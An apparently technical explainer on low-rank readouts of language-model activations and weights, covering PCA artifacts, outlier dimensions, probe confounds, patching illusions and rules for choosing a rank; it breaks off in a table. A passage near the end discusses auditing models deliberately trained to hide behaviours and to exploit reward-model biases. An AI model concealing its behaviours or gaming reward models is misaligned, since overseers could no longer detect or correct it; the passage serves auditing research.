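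Training produces similar curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the roughly 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image network, during training. The PCA spectrum of the weights' path resembled that of a random walk with drift, meaning a constant push in one direction. The first component captured the drift, and plots from the middle of training looked very much like those of a random walk.

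PCA can also produce waves from data that are not random walks. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's result that PCA finds oscillations in any data that change smoothly over time or space. Brief signals that occur at shifted times have the same effect. If the similarity between two positions depends only on the distance between them, the components are close to sine waves. Activations along a text could meet this condition approximately, since nearby tokens share most of their context.

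A higher rank makes the picture more elaborate but no more informative. Each further principal component of a random walk adds a faster wave with less variance, with no natural cutoff. *Representations in Motion* (2026) avoids the problem by using PCA only for illustration. It plots activations from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during tasks such as lying and sycophancy, but measures how they rotate in the full space.

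### When a curve is real

The turning point in such a plot sometimes reflects a real change in what the model has learned. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Some of these networks first learned a general method, ridge regression, and later switched to memorised solutions for the training problems. In a PCA plot of their outputs during training, their paths bent towards ridge regression and then turned away.

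Carroll and colleagues knew that random walks also produce turning points. They trusted the one they found only because it coincided with a separate measurement, the training step at which the network did best on new problems. For a network trained on 128 problems, this was step 14,700 of 150,000. The details of the plot were less reliable, since the curves looked quite different when they used evenly spaced checkpoints instead of including many from early in training.

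Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, compared paths in language models with random walks. They optimised a single input vector until a frozen model could reproduce a text from it, then lengthened the text one token at a time and recorded how the vector moved. For Llama-3.1-8B, 83 components explained 99% of the variance in 4,096 dimensions, while random walks with the same step lengths needed only 51. In three smaller models, the real paths needed slightly fewer components than the random walks (33 against 41 in the largest of the three), so their low dimensionality was mostly what chance would produce.

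The Llama path did have another kind of structure, in that small steps tended to follow small steps and large steps tended to follow large ones. This pattern vanished when Tarasov and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps. They also found that a low-dimensional path doesn't imply a low-dimensional set of solutions. From the same starting point, different learning rates led to equally good vectors that were about 1.5 times as far from one another as from the start.

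Closed loops are easier to tell apart from random walks. If a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, the first two components each account for 50% of the variance and the third accounts for none. A rank-2 projection therefore preserves the circle, and a higher rank adds nothing. A rank-1 projection flattens the circle onto a line, where two different days can land on the same point. The false pattern in this case comes from keeping too few directions.

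*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, documents genuine curved geometry in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will end. Its activations represent the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Attention heads twist this curve, which lets the model estimate how much room is left. A plot alone couldn't have established that the geometry was genuine, because similar counts have similar activations, and smooth data give wave-shaped components anyway. The stronger evidence is that changing the activations affected the model's line breaks as the geometry predicted.

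Evidence for curvature in the path from layer to layer is less direct. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) averages each token's activations at 13 depths of a 768-dimensional model and predicts the next step from the current position. Its baselines draw steps from fixed distributions regardless of position, so they amount to random walks with drift. The paper concludes that the flow is nonlinear, but it measures the flow in 16 principal components shared by all depths. These components keep 83% of the pooled variance and only 12% of the variance at layer 0, so the result is weak evidence about the start of the path.

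*Chaos in reason* (2026) follows a model's last-layer activations from token to token and describes their low-dimensional paths as consistent with deterministic chaos. It measures the correlation dimension of these paths and compares them with random vectors, which do not depend on earlier positions. A random walk is a stricter baseline, because its correlation dimension is only about 2 even in a space of thousands of dimensions.

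### Two features in one direction

Suppose that a model represents formality and politeness along perpendicular directions, with uncorrelated scores s₁ and s₂ of equal variance. Every direction in the plane they span has the same variance, so chance decides which one a rank-1 PCA picks. If it picks the direction halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each, the readout is

(s₁ + s₂)/√2

A single reading that weights formality and politeness equally has a correlation of about 0.71 with both scores. The texts with the highest readings are formal and polite, so an analyst might conclude that the model has a single concept of courtesy. A formal but rude text with scores (1, −1) gets a reading of zero, the same as an average text.

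The variances don't have to be exactly equal. Suppose they are 4.2 and 4.0. With 1,024 samples, the chance covariance between the two scores is typically about 0.13, which turns the top component by

½ arctan(2 × 0.13 / 0.2) ≈ 26°

With 16,384 samples, the rotation is about 9 degrees, though it can be larger because the measured variances also fluctuate. The Davis–Kahan theorem describes this kind of instability when the gap between variances is small. Climate scientists, who use PCA to find large-scale patterns, often see two patterns of similar variance switch order between datasets.

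More data doesn't help if the features are correlated. If the two scores each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3, the halfway direction has variance 1.3 and the direction at right angles to it has variance 0.7. So PCA picks the halfway direction, and its correlation with each score rises to 0.81.

Rank 2 recovers the whole plane, so a probe trained on both components can read formality and politeness separately. But the components are still the sum and the difference of the two scores, so naming them individually would be a mistake. PCA depends only on variances and covariances, so data with very different shapes can have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur. They suggest methods that don't require components to be at right angles, such as independent component analysis,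 though more flexible methods can also produce artifacts.

In Carroll and colleagues' networks, the choice of components affected how clearly the turn towards ridge regression appeared. The turn was visible in the first two components. When they kept four, it was especially sharp in the plot of the second against the fourth, and a rank-2 analysis would not have included that plot.

A single direction can be the right description. If the model computes only one quantity, courtesy, then formality and politeness rise and fall together in every text, and the second component contains only noise. If the model represents formality and politeness as two features, texts that are formal but rude, or polite but casual, spread out along the second component.

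### Outliers that come first

In many models, a few of the numbers in an activation are far larger than the rest. Suppose one of 4,096 numbers has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That number accounts for 10,000/14,095, or 71%, of the variance. Five such numbers would account for 92%, and a rank-5 PCA would capture almost nothing else.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied these "rogue dimensions" in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Rogue dimensions make nearly all tokens falsely look alike. In two XLNet layers, a single dimension out of 768 contributed at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. When one dimension was removed from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones.

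Setting individual dimensions to zero showed that those that dominated similarity were not the ones that most influenced each model's predictions. The dominant dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Standardising the activations, so that every dimension has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word meaning.

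A single token can dominate a spectrum in the same way. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied the marker at the beginning of a text, whose activation in the middle layers can be thousands of times as long as those of other tokens. Let M be its squared length and R the total squared length of the other activations. They proved that

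σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations line up with the first.

For example, if the first activation in a 1,000-token text is 100 times as long as each of the others, then M = 10,000 and R = 999 in units of the others' squared length. Even with α = 0, the top direction holds 91% of the energy. If the other 999 activations are at right angles to one another, their effective rank, computed from squared singular values, is 999. Including the first activation lowers it to about 2.5.

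Earlier work had found that activations seem to become much simpler in the middle layers and then more complex again. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced this to the first token. When they removed the first layer's feed-forward update to that token in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. By their theorem, the entropy would fall even if the other tokens kept all their variety, so a low value can't show that the model has compressed the text. They nevertheless interpret the simpler middle layers as a real stage of the model's computation.

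Excluding outliers can greatly change a layer's measured dimensionality. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean and found that the residual stream in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an effective rank of around 90% of its width. This figure comes from ten million activations across many texts, so it isn't directly comparable with the entropy of a single text, but it is hard to reconcile with a nearly one-dimensional middle layer.

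The problem is worse in some models than in others, as Li and Subramani's component counts showed. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five held 19%. A 1.4-billion-parameter model described in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) has none of the usual outliers because its developers chose an optimizer that avoids them.

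Raising the rank helps when outlier directions fill the first components, because later components can then capture ordinary directions. If five components of a ten-component readout go to outliers, five remain for everything else. Selecting only a readout's largest entries can also fail because outliers crowd out the rest, as with the thresholded Jacobian lens that kept returning commas and spaces.

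Outliers can matter to the model, however. They can steer attention towards particular tokens, and removing them can make a model worse. In *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026), masking the most critical dimension of Qwen-3-8B reduced its performance by 51.3% on average, while masking most other dimensions had a negligible effect. A leading outlier direction can therefore accurately reflect how the model works, even though it carries little information about the meaning of a text.

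### Format in place of content

A trained probe selects directions by how well they predict the labels. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and two numbers in the activation depend on it:

format: h₁ = 3y + noise  
content: h₂ = y + noise

The noise in h₁ and in h₂ has variance 1. The best linear probe uses the score 3h₁ + h₂ and classifies 99.9% of examples correctly. Its accuracy falls to about 50% on texts whose format is unrelated to the label. A probe that used only the content, h₂, would have classified 84% of them correctly.

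The first principal component of these two numbers is also proportional to 3h₁ + h₂, and the two classes have the same distribution along the second, so limiting the rank to 1 doesn't reduce accuracy on the original data. But when the researcher retrains on texts with unrelated formats, a probe with both components can reach 84%, while a probe with only the first stays close to chance. Compressing the data to the first component therefore removes most of the content, even though accuracy on the original data doesn't reveal the loss.

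The confound described earlier from *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* is an example. The 750 problems given to Qwen3-14B came from three benchmarks, one for each type of reasoning, so a probe that detected only the benchmark would appear to detect the type of reasoning. The activations formed three well-separated clusters, each with a different estimated dimension. The paper then predicted each activation from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. Probe accuracy fell from 100% on the original activations to about 33.5% on the remainder, where chance is 33.3%.

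Each type of reasoning came from one benchmark, so subtracting the benchmark's effect removes almost all of the average difference between the types, whether reasoning or format caused it. A linear probe would have dropped to about chance even if the model represented reasoning type perfectly. The paper acknowledges that the procedure may remove genuine signal. The test shows that these data can't separate reasoning from format, but it doesn't show that the model fails to represent reasoning type.

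The probe was still almost perfect when the comparison included only the two benchmarks with four answer options, so the number of options does not fully explain its accuracy. It could also have been using vocabulary or subject matter. Changing the probe's rank would not have shown whether it was detecting the benchmark or the reasoning type, because both give every example the same label.

A clean separation is more convincing when it persists across changes in wording or format. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements about mathematical structures, then tested them on a structure absent from the training data. The AUROC was about 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The same kind of probe trained on word counts scored 0.20, well below chance, which means it usually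 ranked false statements above true ones.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes to identify which of five hidden concepts a model had learned during fine-tuning. It trained them on activations from one of 16 combinations of prompting and fine-tuning conditions, then tested them on the others. The paper reports that the probes transferred well across many of the conditions, so they can't have relied entirely on the format of one prompt. A cue that all the conditions share could still explain some of their success.

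## Does the model use the directions a low-rank readout finds?

A readout can find a property that is in the activations but that the model doesn't use for the task at hand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude read a passage in Spanish and was tested on four tasks: naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, continuing the passage, and noticing a sentence in another language. The Jacobian lens showed the word "Spanish" at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" and "French" components of the activations. After the swap, Claude named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

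A model can also use a property that is missing from a readout. When Claude continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens.

To test whether a model uses a subspace, researchers extend the two interventions described earlier for single directions. They erase the activation's component in the subspace, or patch in the component from another text. Let the columns of V be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, h the activation to change, and h′ the activation from the other text. The changed activation is then

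erasing: h − VVᵀh  
patching: h + VVᵀ(h′ − h)

A swap, as with Spanish and French, measures how much of each of two concept directions is in h and exchanges the two amounts.

A probe's weights can't replace these tests. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the direction of a true/false probe into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the features that lined up best with the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behavior. Removing features chosen partly by how they activate changed it nearly three times as often, in 17.6% of cases.

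### Erasing small subspaces from BERT

Hernandez and Andreas used erasing to test two subspaces that their rank-limited probes had found in BERT, a three-dimensional one that distinguished verb forms and a four-dimensional one that distinguished noun forms. The test sentences put a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Hernandez and Andreas masked the subject or the main verb, erased one subspace from the final activation at that position, and compared BERT's probabilities for the singular and plural forms.

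Erasing the noun subspace made BERT worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" but hardly affected its choice of verb form. Erasing the verb subspace did the reverse. BERT could still predict which part of speech belonged in each gap. The total probability of nouns in the subject position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun subspace, and the total probability of verbs in the verb position fell from 0.54 to 0.50 without the verb subspace.

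Each subspace makes up less than 1% of BERT's 768 dimensions, and each serves as a control for the other. If erasing any small set of directions did general damage, the two erasures would have had similar effects. The evidence is still narrow, because the three test sets had only 13 sentences each, with four variants of each sentence. The erasure also came after BERT's last layer, so it shows that the final prediction step uses these directions, but not whether any earlier layer does.

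### How a patch can succeed along an unused direction

Patching seems to be a stronger test, because the output has to change in a specific way. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can produce exactly the expected output along a direction the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden numbers:

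hidden: h = (x, 0, x)  
output: y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The output does not depend on h₁, although h₁ varies with the input. The output would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call this direction dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in the activation for an input of 5 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component.

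1. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
2. The patch adds 4/√2 times v, or (2, 2, 0), to the first activation.
3. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The network now gives the answer for an input of 5, just as if we had patched h₃. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have left the output at 1. The difference in h₁ sets the size of the patch, and because v also has a component along h₂, the patch moves h₂ to a value it never has on a real input.

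The same thing can happen whenever an activation space contains an ignored direction a that varies with the property and a dormant direction b. Patching along cos α·a + sin α·b moves the activation along b by cos α · sin α times the difference along a. This shift is largest at α = 45°, where it is half the difference. A method that searches for the most effective patch will therefore tend to mix the two directions equally.

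### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small with sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. Given "Mary and John were at the store, and John handed some milk to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to avoid, and that heads in later layers use that signal. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

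Makelov and colleagues found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. They trained one in the hidden numbers of layer 8's feed-forward part and another in the residual stream after that layer. The feed-forward part has 3,072 hidden numbers, and the next matrix maps these to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. They split the feed-forward direction into an ignored part and a connected part. If the model used the direction, patching along the connected part alone should work about as well as patching along the whole direction.

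In the table, "lead lost" is the average fractional drop in the correct name's logit lead over the other name, so 100% means the lead disappears. "Flipped" is the share of prompts on which the wrong name has the higher logit.

| Patch | Feed-forward: lead lost | Feed-forward: flipped | Residual stream: lead lost | Residual stream: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
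| Connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part only | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the ignored part cost the feed-forward direction most of its effect, and patching the whole feed-forward activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. The residual-stream direction worked well with or without its ignored part. (No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so here "connected" means the 192 dimensions that three important heads respond to.)

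The same effect was slightly stronger in 100-dimensional subspaces, so the feed-forward result did not depend much on rank. It also didn't depend on what the layer had learned, since Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even larger effect when they ran the search on a feed-forward part with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output.

They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished without the ignored part. They also showed that such patches correspond closely to rank-one edits of the weights. This could explain the puzzling earlier finding that rank-one edits can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it.

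### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but object to calling the result an "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so a faithful direction can also have a component that the matrix maps to zero.

They support this by applying the test to h₃ in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the connected part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This is 20% of the full effect, so the test rejects the direction even though it carries the signal.

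This result depends on the length of the connected part. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make h₃ look worse, but it makes h₃ look better. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes with rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. The toy network has a single output number and responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so every connected part points along that line, and neither version of the test can separate good directions from bad ones in this network.

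Makelov and colleagues also concede that the toy network's labels are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating the hidden numbers can make the misleading direction play the role of h₃. But they argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix numbers from different components, such as feed-forward layers and the residual stream, which seem to do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments in their reply. They read the 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find anything, and point out that DAS has reached about 85% in other work. They add that a drop in the lead can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest on the other name, the lead halves but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but the leads in GPT-2 were much larger. They averaged about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and losing 46.7% of that lowers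 the odds to about 6 to 1. Several components share the signal, so we wouldn't expect one of them to flip many answers alone.

Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so training may have produced a direction that only forces one answer. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which suggests that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Overfitting can't explain the result of the experiment on names, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

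Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and found flip rates of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward part, so the two sides agree on where the signal is. Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful patch doesn't prove that the model uses a direction on ordinary text, but Wu and colleagues are right that we can't reject a direction just because it has an ignored part. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call a pathway part of the model's mechanism when only an intervention activates it. We shouldn't if the goal is to explain what the model does on ordinary text.

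Later work has moved towards measuring how often this happens. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. They call such a shift harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway.

Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu knew which patches relied on them. On a task about gender, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through planted pathways when these caused unusual activity in individual units. DAS usually succeeded through them even when Liu kept it away from the subspace the model used. This is good evidence that a search for effective patches will exploit an unused pathway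 if one is available, but it doesn't show how common such pathways are in unmodified models.

### Most of the effect in a small share of the variance

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) avoids one source of this problem because its directions aren't trained to make a patch succeed. Its developers used it to test which part of a concept's representation matters. They recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this concept vector with a positive combination of 16 J-lens vectors. They call the set of all positive combinations of a few J-lens vectors the J-space.

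The J-space part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance (squared length). In the first experiment, Claude's task was to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the item for another along either the J-space part of the concept vectors or the rest, with changes of equal size. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. Swaps along the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. Swapping pure J-lens vectors succeeded in 88%.

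The second experiment used questions with an unspoken step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the lens changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, the researchers also built a probe direction for the unspoken concept by averaging activations, without using the lens. They split this direction in the same way, using 25 J-lens vectors, and counted a success only if the new answer ranked first.

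| Experiment | Part of the vector | Share of variance | Success | Success with lens coordinates held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | J-space | 6–7% | 59% | – |
| Naming an item | Rest | about 93% | 5% | 0% |
| Unspoken step | J-space | 10–15% | 61% | – |
| Unspoken step | Rest | 85–90% | 28% | 6% |

The rest of the vector might work only because later layers recompute the concept and add it back to the J-space. For the last column, the researchers prevented this by holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values in all layers and positions. Most of the remaining effect then disappeared.

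The first experiment's result partly follows from the definition of J-lens vectors, which are directions that make the model more likely to produce particular words. The second is more informative because the swapped concept is not the answer. Swapping the unspoken concept also took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the "spider" vector wasn't just encoding the answer, "8".

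The J-space part has 6.5% of the concept vector's squared length, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Using changes of equal size favors this part by making it nearly four times as large relative to the rest. The 59% and 5% therefore compare how strongly the model responds to equal changes, not how much each part contributes in an unmodified activation.

These results show that choosing a rank by the share of variance explained is risky. A compressed version of a concept vector could keep 90% of its variance and still lose the whole J-space part and nearly all of the vector's effect in the first experiment. Ranking directions by J's singular values would not solve this, because the singular values needn't track variance in the activations, and the top-ranked directions may leave out J-lens vectors that a particular concept depends on. No single set of 16 directions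 could replace the J-space either, since different concepts depend on different J-lens vectors.

### Rank-one weight changes with a known answer

Checking whether the leading direction is the important one is usually hard because nobody knows what the model has learned. A forum post avoids this problem by using AuditBench, a set of 56 models that its developers fine-tuned to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and then trained not to admit it. The researchers tested the models' weights rather than their activations. For each model, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, reduced each matrix of differences to rank one, and added the result back to the original model.

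They then asked each truncated model 15 questions about any unusual tendencies, and an AI investigator made ten guesses from the replies. One of the guesses was right 85% to 98% of the time for models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% of the time, close to the benchmark's baseline, for models that had learned it from example conversations.

The researchers suggest that the largest singular direction holds the hidden behavior and the weaker ones hold the effects of training to conceal it, but they haven't verified this. The difference between the models trained on documents and those trained on conversations may have another cause. Before the concealment training, the first group admitted their behavior 59% of the time and the second only 10.5%, so removing the concealment would help much more with the first group.

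Truncation helped here because it changed how the model behaved. One of the full fine-tuned models gave a bland answer about its quirks, while its rank-one version described the hidden behavior in detail. This made the rank-one version more useful to an auditor, even though it was a less accurate copy of the full model.

Rank one also failed on a model with many hidden behaviors. Its developers had trained it to exploit 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The investigator identified none of the biases at rank one and three biases at each of ranks two and three. It suspected that reward models were involved only at rank three. All of these models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which limits the rank of the weight changes, so the method may work less well after ordinary fine-tuning.

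## How should a rank be chosen and the result checked?

The audits of fine-tuned models succeeded at rank one for some hidden behaviors but needed rank three for others, so no single rank suits every purpose. The four common rules for choosing a rank each optimize something different, and they can give very different ranks for the same activations.

### Variance explained

The simplest rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 90% or 95%. This gives the smallest rank that reproduces the sample within a chosen squared error. That is useful for storing data, but a readout doesn't need to reproduce noise and outliers. As earlier examples showed, an outlier dimension can make a single component enough to satisfy the rule, while noise can raise the number required to thousands.

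The reported figure can also be wrong. In *ParaGeo* (2026), which studies variation in how people speak, an early summary gave 32 as the rank that held 95% of the energy. The software had saved only 32 components, so it would have returned 32 whether or not they reached 95%. The paper instead reports a verified figure of 61.8% at rank 16.

### Held-out performance across ranks

A second rule is to fit the readout at several ranks, test each on new data and pick the smallest rank that does nearly as well as the best. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), which predicts brain recordings from language model activations, uses the rank that reaches 99% of peak performance. It calculates this rank for weakly, moderately and well-predicted brain signals and takes the largest. It excludes performance curves that peak at a correlation of 0.005 or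 less, because 99% of such a small peak is not meaningful.

PCA and reduced-rank regression can give very different ranks. If the only useful direction is the 200th principal component, PCA needs 200 components to include it, while reduced-rank regression needs only one. A high rank from PCA may therefore mean only that the property lies along low-variance directions.

This rule optimises average prediction, so it can drop a direction that matters only for a rare label. It also favours ranks that let the probe use confounds. The highest of several scores is partly due to luck. If nine ranks were equally good and their scores had independent errors of about 1 point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The final accuracy should therefore be measured on data not used to choose the rank.

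### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, counts the components that are stronger than noise. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe the usual version:

1. Arrange the centred activations in a table with one row per activation and one column per dimension.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Every column keeps its variance, but any relationship between columns is now due to chance.
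3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled table. Repeat with new shuffles, 19 times by default.
4. Keep the first component if its singular value is larger than the first singular value of every shuffled table. Compare the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

If the data are pure noise, the original table's first singular value has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest among the 20 tables, so the method wrongly finds a component 5% of the time.

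Parallel analysis sets its threshold from shuffled data, so the threshold adapts to the size of the sample, unlike a fixed cutoff. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses it to look for common factors in AI benchmark scores. The second factor had an eigenvalue of 1.49, so an older rule that keeps every eigenvalue above 1 would have kept it. Parallel analysis rejected it because shuffled scores often produced second eigenvalues that large, with a 95th percentile of 1.92.

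One very strong component can hide weaker ones, a problem that Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 samples, each column's variance doubles if we add a direction that is spread evenly over all the columns and holds half of the total variance. Shuffling breaks up this direction but leaves its variance as extra noise, so the threshold rises from 2.25 to 4.5 and the feature's eigenvalue of 4.33 no longer passes. To fix this, Dobriban and Owen subtract each accepted component before setting the next threshold, which here would return the threshold to about 2.25.

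A rogue dimension can cause a different failure, in which the procedure stops at rank zero. All of the dimension's variance is in one column, so every shuffled table has nearly the same top singular value as the original, and the first comparison can fail. Dividing each column by its standard deviation beforehand prevents this.

Shuffling also treats tokens as independent. In the earlier case of 1,024 activations repeated 16 times each, the real noise edge is 9, but the edge estimated from shuffled tables is 2.25, so parallel analysis would accept hundreds of noise components. Shuffling whole passages as blocks would preserve the dependence. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) mentions a block version from genetics.

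Other variants handle other kinds of noise. *Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension* (2025) notes that shuffling can fail badly when some entries are noisier than others. It randomly flips the signs of entries instead, which leaves each entry's size unchanged. For heavy-tailed data, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) replaces each value with its position in sorted order before shuffling.

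### The Gavish–Donoho cutoff

A component can be strong enough to detect but still so inaccurate that including it increases the error. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) derived the threshold above which including a component reduces the error. They assume an n × n matrix Y = X + σZ, where X has low rank and the entries of Z are independent noise with variance 1, and they measure error as the squared Frobenius distance between the estimate and X.

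The cutoff follows from the spiked formulas. Measure singular values in units of √n σ, which puts the noise edge at 2. A true singular value x above 1 appears in the data as y = x + 1/x, and the estimated input and output directions each have a squared cosine of 1 − 1/x² with the true ones. The squared error from this component is then

x² if we drop it  
2 + 3/x² if we keep it

Keeping a singular component is better than dropping it when x² is greater than 3, which means y is greater than √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, or about 2.309. In the original units, the cutoff is 2.309√n σ. If σ is unknown, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value, because the median for pure noise is about 0.81√n σ.

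Cutting at the true rank can be worse, because a component with x just above 1 adds an error of about 5 if we keep it and 1 if we drop it. The "elbow" in a plot of singular values is also a poor place to cut, because it lies near the noise edge.

Activation matrices are rarely square, and Gavish and Donoho give constants for non-square matrices. The table below applies these constants to the 4,096-dimensional example, with the cutoffs converted to eigenvalues.

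| Samples | Feature's eigenvalue | Noise edge | Gavish–Donoho cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4.33 | 2.25 | 3.09 |
| 4,096 | 5.33 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 1,024 | 9.33 | 9 | 12.36 |

With 4,096 samples, keeping the feature and dropping it give the same error. With 1,024 samples, parallel analysis would probably keep the feature and the Gavish–Donoho cutoff would drop it. Both decisions are reasonable, because the feature is detectable but its estimated direction is inaccurate.

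The median rule is unreliable when the median singular value isn't noise. A tuned lens starts training as the identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1. The cutoff would be 2.858, so the rule would discard the whole matrix. For a noise-free 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose i-th singular value is 1/√i, the rule would keep 250 directions and discard 3,846 real ones. The rule suits noisy samples of a low-rank signal, but a trained readout's weights often don't fit that description.

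### Shrinking instead of cutting

A cutoff keeps a component at full strength or removes it. Shrinkage keeps it at reduced strength. In the same units, the best strength for a component with observed singular value y is

√(y² − 4)

or zero if y is below 2. Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, prove that no other rule of this kind has a lower squared error in large matrices. The error per component is 2 − 1/x², so it never exceeds 2, compared with a worst case of 3 for the best cutoff. Soft thresholding, which subtracts the same amount from every singular value, has a worst case of 6 because it also weakens strong components that need no correction.

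In the example with 4,096 samples, the observed singular value is 2.31 and the true one is 1.73, but the best strength is only 1.15. It is below the true value because the estimated directions are partly wrong, and a strong component in a wrong direction adds error. The best strength also depends on how we measure error. Minimising the operator norm of the error gives 1.73, and minimising its nuclear norm gives 0.58.

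*OptShrink* (Nadakuditi, 2013) calculates the weights from the data for a wider range of noise. *On the Noise Sensitivity of the Randomized SVD* (2023) explains that sketched data need their own formulas because sketching adds noise that the ordinary formulas don't account for. Yang and colleagues give such formulas for estimating a covariance matrix after sketching.

Shrinkage is a good choice for making accurate predictions. It's less helpful for getting a short list of directions to inspect, since it keeps every direction above the noise edge. It also leaves the directions unchanged, so it can't separate two features that PCA has merged.

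### Five checks and what they catch

A well-chosen rank can still produce an artifact. Each of the following checks catches a different kind.

| Check | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
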